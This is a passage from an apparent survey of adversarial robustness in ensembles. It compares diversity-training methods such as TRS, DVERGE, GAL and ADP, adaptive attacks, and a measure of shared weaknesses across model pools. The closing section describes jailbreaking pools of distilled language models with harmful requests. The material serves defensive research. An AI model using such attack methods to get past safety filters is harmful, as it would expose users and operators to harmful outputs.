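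The training method in *TRS* therefore has two penalties for each pair of members. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their loss gradients, which is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal rather than opposite. The second encourages smoothness. Because a lack of smoothness is hard to penalise directly, the method searches for the point near each training picture where the two members' gradients are longest, and penalises their length there. As the theory predicts, the cosine penalty alone wasn't enough, and an ensemble trained with only that penalty had 0% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

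Another theorem in *TRS* suggests that the need for accuracy limits how diverse an ensemble's members can be. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a surrogate and a target each misclassify at most 5% of ordinary pictures. Suppose also that an attack fools the surrogate 95% of the time, and that the probability of any event differs by at most 10 percentage points between the altered and ordinary pictures. The two classifiers can then disagree on at most 5 + 5 + 10 = 20% of the altered pictures, so the attack must fool the target at least 75% of the time.

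However, this theorem hardly applies to the usual attacks. If the altered pictures pass for ordinary ones, and the surrogate is right about nearly all ordinary pictures, most of the altered pictures must look like real examples of the wrong class. Small perturbations rarely make them look that way. Accurate members must agree on ordinary pictures, but they can disagree about most adversarial noise without contradicting the theorem.

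### Smoother members fail together

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a drawback of smoothness that *TRS* doesn't show. They lowered each model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, by capping how much each layer can stretch its input. In ensembles of three ResNet-18s, a lower cap made each member more robust on its own but increased the transfer of attacks among members.

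They offer a short inequality as motivation. If the losses of F and G both have Lipschitz constant L, then on attacks built against F within a budget ε, the average losses of the two models differ by at most

2Lε + (the difference between their average losses on unaltered pictures).

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, two models that start with equal losses can end up with losses as much as 1.0 apart. With L = 0.1, the gap can't exceed 0.1, so a small L forces the models to respond alike. This doesn't prove that attacks transfer more, because both models could resist the attack. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call the link between a small L and greater transfer a conjecture, and their evidence for it is empirical. They suggest that capping L leaves fewer ways to fit the data, so separately trained ensemble members end up more similar.

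*TRS* says that smoothness reduces transfer and *LOTOS* says that it increases it, but the two papers define transfer differently. *TRS* counts attacks that fool both models, as a share of all attacks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count only the attacks that fooled the first model, and ask how many of those fool the second. Here is an invented example in which both papers are right:

| Members | Attacks that fool F | Of those, also fool G | Fool both, of all attacks |
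|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Smoother | 30% | 80% | 24% |

Smoothing an ensemble's models lowers the transfer rate from 45% to 24% as *TRS* defines it and raises it from 50% to 80% as *LOTOS* defines it. The smoother models are individually more robust, but voting among them adds less protection because an attack that fools one usually fools the others.

The two papers also measure smoothness differently, with *LOTOS* using the Lipschitz constant, which limits how large the gradient can be, and *TRS* using β, which limits how fast the gradient can change. But the penalty that *TRS* uses in practice shrinks gradients, which is close to lowering the Lipschitz constant. By the reasoning in *LOTOS*, that penalty should make the ensemble's members fail together more often, and the cosine penalty has to offset this effect.

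*LOTOS* also proposes a training method of the same name, meant to offset this effect. The method finds the direction that a layer in one member amplifies most and penalises the corresponding layer in every other member for responding strongly to it. A stricter penalty further reduces transfer among members but also reduces each member's own robustness.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared ensembles of different sizes under attacks from independently trained surrogates. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack.

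| Members | One | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Capped layers | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Capped layers with LOTOS | not given | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Using nine ordinary networks instead of one raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, from about 16% to 17%. If the nine had failed independently, and those that failed on a picture had all given the same wrong answer, a majority would have been right less than 1% of the time. The ensemble's 17% is what one would expect if its members nearly always failed on the same pictures. Adding members helped much only when they were trained to differ. This is good evidence that diversity training can also reduce the transfer of attacks from surrogates outside the ensemble, at least when the surrogates are ordinary or capped networks of the same design.

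### An ensemble with secret labels

Gradient penalties make ensemble members differ in ways an attacker can study and copy. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) instead bases the differences on secret random choices and proves a security result under a stated assumption.

The ensemble is built from M networks that each answer a yes-or-no question:

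1. For each network, the defender tosses a coin for every class and assigns the class to +1 or −1. One network might learn to separate cats, ships and trucks from everything else.
2. The coin tosses give each class a code of M signs, one from each network. The defender keeps the codes secret.
3. To classify a picture, the ensemble runs all M networks and finds the class whose code differs from their answers in the fewest places.
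4. If the answers differ from that code in fewer than rM places, the ensemble returns the class. Otherwise it declines to answer.

The threshold r is a small fraction. An attacker succeeds only if the ensemble returns a wrong class, so declining to classify counts as a successful defence.

Two random codes differ in about half their places. With M = 100 and r = 0.1, the networks' answers for a cat picture initially differ from the cat code in at most nine places. To get the answer "dog", an attacker has to make them differ from the dog code in at most nine places, which typically means changing at least 32 of the 100 answers. The attacker knows the training data and the training algorithm but doesn't know which question any network is answering.

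The security assumption concerns one such network when its coin tosses put the true class and the attacker's chosen class on opposite sides and assign the other classes at random. Shi and colleagues assume that any single permitted perturbation fails to change the network's answer for some share δ of the possible assignments, and that δ doesn't shrink too quickly as the number of classes grows. This is a much weaker requirement than ordinary robustness, because the attack may succeed on most of the assignments.

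The ensemble then amplifies this small failure rate. In about half the networks the two classes are on the same side, and the attacker doesn't need to change anything. In the other half the attack fails with probability at least δ. So the answers should differ from the chosen class's code in at least δ/2 of the places, while the ensemble accepts only a share below r. If r is less than δ/2, the probability that the attacker gets the chosen class is at most

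exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With M = 500, δ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, this is about one in 22,000. (An attacker who would accept any wrong class has more chances, so with ten classes the bound is up to nine times higher.)

The threshold r must exceed the networks' error rate on unaltered pictures, or the ensemble will decline to classify too many of them. But raising r from 0.1 to 0.15 in this example increases the bound from one in 22,000 to 8%. Shi and colleagues therefore consider their design incompatible with adversarial training, which would make the networks less accurate on unaltered pictures and force the defender to raise r.

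The theorem also allows queries, but the attacker must choose them all before seeing any answers. It therefore covers one round of the substitute training that Papernot and colleagues introduced, but not later rounds or attacks like the Square Attack, which choose each query based on earlier answers.

The proof looks too optimistic even for queries fixed in advance. It relies on a single network almost never deciding the ensemble's answer, so that an attacker learns nothing about that network's question from the answers. With M = 500 and r = 0.1, the formula in the proof puts the chance that one network decides the answer below 10⁻⁷⁹ for each query. But the formula treats every combination of the 500 networks' answers as equally likely, and for a real picture they cluster around the code of its class. If an attacker sends a picture on which the networks disagree with that code 10% of the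 time, the number of disagreements equals the threshold about 6% of the time, and one network can then decide the outcome. The bound for a pure transfer attacker doesn't depend on this step, because that attacker sends no queries.

It does depend on δ, which Shi and colleagues estimated on CIFAR-10. They trained 40 networks with random labels and attacked them with perturbations of ℓ∞ norm at most 8/255, made on an ordinary ten-class network. For most pairs of classes and most images, the attack failed on a sizable fraction of the networks, as the assumption requires.

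The exception was the frog class. Many pictures of other classes were vulnerable when the attacker tried to get them classified as "frog", and the attack seemed to work best on deer. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs look so different from the other nine classes that a network learns a separate frog detector whichever classes are grouped with frogs. An attacker can then trigger that detector without knowing the labels. If δ is close to zero for such a picture, δ/2 is below r and the theorem gives no guarantee.

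Forty networks also give only a rough estimate of δ. About half of them put a given pair of classes on opposite sides. If an attack truly failed on 5% of label assignments, it would still succeed on all 20 of those networks 36% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the whole ensemble with ten rounds of substitute training, which the theorem doesn't cover. The ensemble kept good accuracy at low thresholds, counting refusals as correct. But this was a fairly weak test, because the substitute was a two-layer network and the attack was FGSM. The assumption covers every permitted perturbation, while the estimate of δ used only two attacks from one ordinary surrogate. Since the data and the training algorithm are public, an attacker could train hundreds of networks with random labels and search for a perturbation that changes the answers of nearly all of them.

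## How have diverse ensembles done under attack?

Researchers have tested the diversity argument mainly by training small ensembles on CIFAR-10 and attacking them. Later papers compare the training methods ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS. Each method trains several copies of one small network, usually a ResNet-20, and averages their class probabilities. They differ in what kind of disagreement between members lowers the training loss.

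### What each method rewards

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting. It lets the members agree on the correct class and rewards them for disagreeing about the others. For each training picture, take a member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scale that list to length 1. The lists from all K members form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity is

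ED = det(MᵀM).

For two members this is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. If one member gives all its leftover probability for a cat picture to "dog" and the other gives it all to "frog", ED is 1. If both choose "dog", it is 0. Training minimises

Σ Lₖ − α·H(F) − β·log(ED),

where Lₖ is member k's ordinary loss and H(F) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the ensemble is unsure. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term can't work alone. Without the entropy term, the lowest loss comes from giving the correct class all the probability, which leaves nothing for the members to disagree about.

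ADP's loss is computed only on unaltered images, so ADP adds only about 10% to training time. But this also means the loss doesn't measure whether an attack on one member fools another.

GAL, the gradient alignment loss, is Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty on the cosines between members' gradients. Its exact form is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇Lₐ, ∇L_b)), summed over all pairs of members a and b.

Kariyappa and Qureshi add the penalty to the average loss with a weight of 0.5. The penalty is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine between the gradients of any two members, so it affects the most similar pair most. They also replace the usual activation function, ReLU, with a version that has a slight slope for negative inputs. ReLU is flat there, which makes many gradient entries zero and leaves the penalty little to adjust.

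Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, start from the idea of non-robust features. Take a picture x of a cat and an unrelated picture xₛ of a ship. Within a training budget, alter the ship until one of member j's internal layers responds almost as it does to the cat. A person still sees a ship in the result, x′ⱼ, but member j tends to call it a cat. Every other member i then learns to call it a ship:

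min over fᵢ of 𝔼[ Σ L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), yₛ) ], summed over all members j other than i.

Here yₛ is the label "ship". The trainer makes new altered pictures for every batch and updates the members in turn. Member i can lower this loss by using non-robust features different from member j's, without giving up such features altogether as adversarial training would require.

For each pair of members F and G, *TRS* penalises

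λₐ·|cos(∇L_F, ∇L_G)| + λ_b·max over x̂ near x of ( ‖∇L_F(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇L_G(x̂)‖₂ ).

These are the cosine and smoothness penalties described earlier. The smoothness penalty is slow because it requires searching for x̂. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ADP, 139 with GAL, 350 with DVERGE and 1,292 with TRS. Yang and colleagues needed 10.5 hours for DVERGE and 11.5 for adversarial training, so the more effective diversity methods save little or no computation over it.

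### Results at the same budgets

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three ResNet-20s. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Transferred attack, 0.03 | White-box attack, 0.01 | White-box attack, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
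| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 10.2% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 65.8% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% |

All rows but one come from Yang and colleagues. They used ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20s to generate the transferred attacks, made 30 altered versions of each picture, and counted a picture as correct only if the target classified all 30 versions correctly. The TRS row comes from *TRS*, which used a similar test with 18 versions. The two tests seem comparable, since DVERGE scored 49.8% in the *TRS* test.

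GAL, DVERGE and TRS clearly resist attacks transferred from these surrogates, but ADP doesn't. The white-box gains are much smaller. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, DVERGE keeps 51.0% accuracy under transferred attack but 2.2% under white-box attack. The adversarially trained ensemble keeps 73.2% under transferred attack and 48.2% under white-box attack.

Adversarial training leads in every column with an attack, but its clean accuracy is 14 points lower than DVERGE's, and its lead depends on how much the attacker changes the input. Under transferred attacks with a budget of 0.01, DVERGE scores 83.2% and the adversarially trained ensemble 76.3%. At 0.02, DVERGE falls behind, with 69.7% against 74.8%. So a defender who expects only very small transferred changes has a reason to prefer DVERGE.

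Kariyappa and Qureshi reported better results for GAL in their original paper. Their ensemble of five ResNet-20s kept 50.0% accuracy at 0.03 under the worst of five transferred attacks, compared with 33.3% in Yang and colleagues' stricter test. But in the original experiments, GAL alone did worse than ensemble adversarial training, an older method that trains on a frozen network's attacks. An ensemble trained that way kept 65.9% accuracy under the worst attack and had higher clean accuracy (87.9% against 84.0%). Using both methods raised accuracy under attack to 71.3%, so GAL still helped.

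If members fail in different ways, adding more of them should help. It does for DVERGE, whose accuracy under transferred attack rises from 51.0% with three members to 65.0% with eight. Ordinary ensembles stay at zero. GAL falls from 39.8% to 21.7%, even though its white-box accuracy at 0.01 rises from 9.3% to 38.8%. The earlier linear example of members with opposed private parts behaves a little like GAL, since averaging cancels those parts and leaves what outside surrogates share. But gradient masking could produce the same pattern, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

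### DVERGE's training budget

DVERGE has its own perturbation budget during training, which limits how far the ship picture may change. Yang and colleagues varied it:

| Members | Training budget | No attack | Transferred attack, 0.03 | White-box attack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.03 | 92.9% | 4.2% | 22.7% |
| Three | 0.05 | 92.7% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Three | 0.07 | 91.4% | 53.2% | 40.0% |
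| Five | 0.03 | 92.3% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Five | 0.05 | 91.5% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| Five | 0.07 | 90.2% | 66.5% | 42.3% |

A larger training budget lowers clean accuracy by one or two points and greatly increases resistance to transferred attacks. With three members, accuracy under transferred attack rises by 49 points while clean accuracy falls by 1.5. White-box accuracy improves less, and with five members it drops again at the largest budget. Ensembles of eight follow the same pattern as ensembles of five.

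A training budget larger than the attacker's works better than one that matches it. Training three members with a budget of 0.03 gives them almost no protection against transferred changes of the same size. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a larger budget helps because it allows bigger changes to the ship, so the altered picture matches the cat more closely inside member j and is harder for the other members to classify.

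### Transfer among members is a poor guide

The same experiments show that the transfer rate among members can be a poor predictor of the transfer rate onto the ensemble. With three members and a training budget of 0.03, an attack built on one DVERGE member fooled another only 8% to 10% of the time, but outside attacks of the same size left the ensemble with 4.2% accuracy. Raising the training budget to 0.07 cut transfer among members only slightly further, to between 3% and 6%, but raised accuracy under outside attacks to 53.2%.

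The outside test was harsher because the ensemble failed on a picture if any one of 30 attempts succeeded. The kind of attack probably matters too, because attacks on several ordinary networks at once rely on weaknesses those networks share, and all three ensemble members may still have those weaknesses.

The rate of transfer among members and the success rate of outside attacks can move in opposite directions. In the five-member ensemble with a training budget of 0.07, 79% of the attacks on one member fooled a particular other member, but the ensemble resisted outside attacks better than the versions with smaller training budgets did. Yang and colleagues also found that matching the cat in deeper layers produced less transfer among members than matching it in shallow ones, but left only 33% to 37% accuracy under outside attacks, compared with about 50% for the shallow layers.

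Between 60% and 70% of attacks transferred from one member of the ADP ensemble to another, while more than 80% transferred between two of the three members of the GAL ensemble. Yet GAL kept 39.8% accuracy under outside attacks, while ADP's fell to 0%.

### Re-testing ADP

ADP's original results looked far better than its row in the first table. Pang and colleagues had used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. The later papers used 50 steps, each a fifth of the budget, and five random starts. Here is the accuracy of three-member ensembles in each test:

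| Test | Training | White-box attack, 0.01 | White-box attack, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 10 steps | Ordinary | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Pang and colleagues, 10 steps | ADP | 48.4% | 30.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, 50 steps | Ordinary | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, 50 steps | ADP | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| *TRS*, 50 steps | ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |

Ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, can move a pixel value by at most one full budget. PGD starts from a random point, so a value that starts below the original can't reach the upper limit even if all ten steps go up. The attack also has no spare steps to correct a wrong one. The first attack was indeed weak, since it left the ordinary ensemble with 23.4% accuracy, while the longer attack left it with 1.1%.

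The entropy term accounted for 20 of the 25 points ADP originally gained at 0.01, where accuracy was already 43.2% with the diversity term switched off. Pang and colleagues found that the entropy term also makes the members more diverse, which makes it harder to separate the effects of entropy and diversity. Still, a term that makes predictions less certain might simply slow down a short attack.

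*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had already found that ADP was not robust. According to *TRS*, attacks that ran for enough steps to converge defeated it. Yang and colleagues noticed a further sign of gradient masking in their own tests. At a budget of 0.02, eight ADP members kept 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack but only 0.4% under transferred attack. By the risk inequality, the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

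The transferred attack also undercuts ADP's rationale. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that black-box attacks on ADP should fail if it reduced transfer between networks. Against attacks from ordinary surrogates, three ADP members scored 20.9% at a budget of 0.01 and 0.6% at 0.02. An ordinary ensemble scored 9.6% at 0.01.

### Other combined defences

After breaking ADP, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* turned to an ensemble based on error-correcting codes. Each member learns a different random split of the classes into two groups. This resembles the secret-label ensemble of Shi and colleagues, except that the attacker knows the splits. The designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. That budget allows an attacker to turn every picture grey, so the original attack must have failed to find adversarial examples that were within the budget.

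A related single-network defence assigns each class a fixed target vector and picks the class whose vector is nearest to the network's output. An attack using the standard loss reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%. An attack that targeted the decision rule, by moving the output directly towards a wrong class's vector, reduced it to less than 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

Much the same happened to the multi-scale network that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan presented in 2024, which uses its internal layers as an ensemble. It lost most of the accuracy it had shown under AutoAttack when Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy that used a simpler voting rule.

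Combining defences of different kinds has a longer record of failure. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied feature squeezing, which runs one classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. If the three outputs differ too much, the system rejects the picture. The two kinds of squeezing should complement each other, because reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few.

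He and colleagues attacked up to 100 pictures from each data set and found an adversarial example for every one, against either kind of squeezing. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the change:

| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |

Reducing the colour levels forced the attacker to make larger changes, though these were still hard to see on CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing gave no protection, and the combined detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. He et al. reached the same conclusion about an ensemble of specialist classifiers and about three detectors that other groups had designed independently. They suggest that adversarial examples transfer between defences as well as between models, so a second defence often stops few of the examples that the first one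 missed.

### Attacking every member at once

A white-box attacker can use the gradient of the averaged prediction, which depends on every member, so an attack on one member doesn't need to transfer to the rest.

Let pₘ be the probability that member m gives to the correct class, and let Lₘ = −log pₘ be its loss. The loss of the averaged prediction is −log of the mean of the pₘ, and its gradient is

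∇L = Σ wₘ∇Lₘ, with wₘ = pₘ / (p₁ + … + p_M).

The attack gives most weight to the members that are still most confident in the right answer. If the right answer is "cat" and three members give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, their weights are 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. As the first member's confidence drops, its weight falls and the attack shifts to the second. PGD does this automatically because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

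Diversity still increases the perturbation budget an attacker needs. In the linear account, K members with perpendicular gradients multiply that budget by √K, and roughly the same factor applies to ℓ∞ budgets if the gradients are spread over many pixels. Going from three members to eight should therefore multiply the budget by √(8/3), or about 1.63. DVERGE's results fit this surprisingly well. Three members kept 37.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Eight kept 56.5% at 0.01 and 26.3% at 0.02, and linear interpolation gives about 37% at 0.0163.

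The close match is partly luck, since DVERGE's members aren't linear and the two ensembles had different training budgets. But the square root explains why adding members improves white-box robustness slowly. By the same calculation, a DVERGE ensemble would need about 44 members to match the 48% that three adversarially trained members keep at a budget of 0.03.

### Weak members

*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens inside an ensemble under white-box attack. Its method trains each member to resist attacks on itself. If an attack on one member also fools a second, the method trains the second to be unsure about that picture, so that its wrong answer has little effect on the average. If the second member still classifies the picture correctly, the method trains it to keep doing so.

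They compared this with a version of ADP that also had adversarial training. Each ensemble had two members, and PGD attacked the whole ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The results divide the test pictures as follows:

| Outcome under attack | ADP | Bui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Both members right | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| One right, ensemble right | 17.2% | 5.6% |
| One right, ensemble wrong | 7.6% | 5.0% |
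| Both wrong | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The first two rows add up to the ensemble's accuracy, which is 42.9% for ADP and 45.5% for the other method. ADP's members disagree more often, and the ensemble classifies 17.2% of the pictures correctly because of this. But each member is weaker on its own, with ADP's two members keeping 31% and 33% accuracy under direct attack, compared with about 41% for each of the other ensemble's members.

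Attacks also transferred less between the ADP members. When an attack was built on one member, the other stayed about 30 points more accurate, compared with 17 points for the other method. So the ensemble with more transfer between its members was more robust. Bui and colleagues conclude that an ensemble can't withstand white-box attacks unless its members can withstand direct ones. The difference of 2.6 points is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the DVERGE results also support it, since attacks hardly transfer between DVERGE's members and white-box attacks still defeat the ensemble.

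In the component tests in *TRS*, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01 was 0% with the cosine penalty alone. It rose to 15.7% when training also penalised large gradients at the training images, and to 50.5% when it penalised the largest gradients near those images. Small gradients make each member harder to attack directly, so part of TRS's success probably comes from stronger members.

### Adding diversity to adversarial training

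If members need to be robust individually, the natural next step is to combine the two kinds of training. Yang and colleagues did this with five-member ensembles, and both attacks in the table have a budget of 0.03:

| Training | No attack | Transferred attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 55.0% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial training | 78.6% | 73.8% | 48.5% |
| Both | 83.4% | 76.6% | 42.2% |

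Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raises accuracy under transferred attack by 2.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.8 points. The attack therefore lowers the combined ensemble's accuracy by 2 points more than it lowers that of the ensemble with adversarial training alone. The benefit is a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but accuracy under white-box attack falls by 6 points.

The combination changed less with TRS. Among CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% under transfer attacks at 0.03 and from 76.1% to 76.6% under white-box PGD at 0.02.

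Bui and colleagues' test of ADP is more demanding because it also includes AutoAttack. Each row below shows an adversarially trained three-member ensemble. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

| Data set and network | AutoAttack, without ADP | AutoAttack, with ADP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 18.4% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, plain convolutional network | 25.5% | 28.1% |
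| CIFAR-100, plain convolutional network | 15.8% | 23.0% |

For the ResNets, ADP led by 1.3 points under 250 steps of PGD, but AutoAttack removed that lead and cut both scores by more than half. A drop that large is unusual for adversarially trained networks and suggests that PGD was a poor measure of robustness in this experiment. ADP helped on CIFAR-100, where it also raised clean accuracy by 12 points, though a two-member version gained nothing under AutoAttack.

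Bui and colleagues also defend ADP against one of the tests in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. That test started from images with changes of up to 0.15, while ADP's adversarial training had covered changes of only 0.01 to 0.05. Bui and colleagues consider this unfair because the starting images alone cut accuracy to 0.1%. An attack may start with a large change and then shrink it, so their objection matters only if the final images also exceeded the perturbation budget. In their gentler version of the test, ADP still did no better than the adversarially trained ensemble without it, scoring 38.3% against 39.3%.

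### How strong were the surrogates?

The transfer attacks used to test DVERGE were strong for 2020. They ran for 100 steps against whole ensembles of surrogates and used momentum, random resizing or a method that favours the shortcut connections in ResNets. The surrogates also had the same architecture as the members of the target ensembles, which usually helps the attacker a great deal, as TransferBench later confirmed.

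But every surrogate in the main comparison had ordinary training, so the first table doesn't show how DVERGE or TRS would do against surrogates trained in other ways. The tests of PubDef and of slightly robust surrogates suggest that other kinds of training can make a surrogate more dangerous, though not in every setting.

Yang and colleagues did test one better-informed attacker, who knows the training method and uses it to train surrogates. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy was as follows:

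| Target | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates with the same training method |
|---|---|---|
| GAL, three members | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| GAL, eight members | 21.7% | 5.4% |
| DVERGE, three members | 51.0% | 23.8% |
| DVERGE, eight members | 65.0% | 32.0% |

DVERGE loses about half its accuracy and GAL loses more. The attacker needs only the training data and the published method, not queries or the target's parameters. Much of the protection in the first table therefore depends on the attacker using ordinary surrogates. The TRS figure of 65.8% comes from ordinary surrogates, so it is comparable with DVERGE's 51.0%, not its 23.8%.

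## Do separately deployed AI models share the same weaknesses?

The designer of an ensemble can train its members to fail on different inputs, but nobody does this for the AI models that different companies deploy. Those models are only as diverse as the companies' separate choices of data, design and training make them, so an input that defeats one may defeat many. As an early example, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games. The same attack also worked against two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

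### Counting the inputs an attacker needs

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure how far a pool of models shares its weaknesses. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in it. Take one original input and a pool of M models, and let C(x′) be the set of models that a permitted alteration x′ defeats. For a chosen share c of the pool,

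SAR = (1/M) · min { |V| : the sets C(x′) for x′ in V together contain at least cM models }.

Here V is a set of permitted inputs and |V| is its size. A model counts as defeated if any input in V defeats it. If no such set defeats enough models, SAR is 1. A low SAR means a few inputs can defeat enough models because the models share weaknesses.

Suppose there are four pools of ten models, and an attacker can always defeat any single model they target. The models in each pool are divided into groups, and an input that defeats one model defeats every model in its group and no others.

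| Groups in the pool | Success against single models | Transfer rate among models | SAR for 70% of the pool | SAR for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of ten | 100% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Groups of six and four | 100% | 47% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One group of seven, three models alone | 100% | 47% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ten models alone | 100% | 0% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All four pools have the same success rate against single models. The middle two also have the same transfer rate, and which of them is safer depends on the attacker's goal. In the pool with a group of seven, one input defeats seven models, but defeating all ten takes four inputs. In the pool with groups of six and four, defeating all ten takes only two.

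SAR assumes the tester can access every model in the pool. It therefore measures the weaknesses the models share, but a black-box attacker might not be able to find the inputs that exploit them.

Finding the exact smallest set of inputs is too hard for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy method. They look for an input that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat with the rest. This can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose one input defeats models 1, 2 and 3, another defeats 4, 5 and 6, and a third defeats 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method starts with the third input and then needs both of the others, although the first two would have been enough.

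They prove that the greedy count is at most 1 + (ln τ)/α times the true minimum, where τ is the number of models to defeat and α is the share of the best input's coverage that the search is guaranteed to achieve at each step. For ten models, the factor is 3.3 with a perfect search (α = 1) and 5.6 with α = 0.5. In practice nobody knows α, so a weak attack makes a pool look more diverse than it is, just as it makes a single model look more robust than it is.

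### Pools of image classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested pools of 20 handwritten-digit classifiers. The low-diversity networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting parameters. The medium-diversity networks also differed in how they were trained, and the high-diversity pool mixed several designs as well. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the high-diversity pool had substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR was still the highest at larger budgets.

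Diversity may not be the only reason, because 16 of the 20 high-diversity networks were convolutional, while the other pools had none. If convolutional networks are individually harder to fool, that alone could raise the pool's SAR. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the pools' individual robustness as similar, which would limit this effect.

The next experiment avoids the problem by following the same networks over time. A ResNet-18 with 99.5% accuracy labelled 240,000 more digits, and all 20 high-diversity networks trained on those labels. This is called distillation, with the ResNet-18 as the teacher. After distillation, the number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate against single networks barely changed.

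The networks came to share more weaknesses, but the teacher may not be the cause. It was so accurate that it probably labelled nearly every digit correctly. Much of the effect could therefore come from training all 20 networks on the same new pictures, regardless of where the labels came from.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison, of models that were not designed as a group, in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 public ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, attacked each with PGD at a budget of 8/255, and tested the altered images on the others. They also compared ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Their scores are logarithms of transfer rates, so the percentages below are converted from the average scores.

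| Networks compared | Average score | Typical transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s with different random starts | 4.23 | 69% |
| ResNet-50s with different optimiser settings | 4.05 | 57% |
| ResNet-50s with different training methods | 3.27 | 26% |
| The 69 different architectures | 2.73 | 15% |

Diversity comes mostly from changing a network's design, since retraining the same design from a new random start adds little. The broad type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most, but the design of the layer that first processes the image also mattered. Each of these attacks used one surrogate network, and an input built to defeat many networks at once would probably succeed more often.

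Defences can also share weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built attacks on one purifier and tested them on others that filter, compress or regenerate the picture, using the same classifier each time. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Some defenders switch between purifiers at random so that attackers can't predict which one they will face, but this helps little if the same altered picture gets past most of them. Attacks transferred much less often among the adversarially trained classifiers the team tested.

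### Language models with a shared teacher

Developers often fine-tune language models on answers from a stronger model. To see whether this creates shared weaknesses, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used 100 harmful requests and counted a model as defeated if an automated judge classified its response as harmful. One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The other had eight models from five developers. The models first trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. (An appendix describes the second teacher as Opus 4.5.)

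The table gives the mean number of inputs needed per request. When the search couldn't defeat enough models, the count was the size of the pool.

| Pool and goal | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, defeat all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, defeat half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, defeat all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, defeat half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

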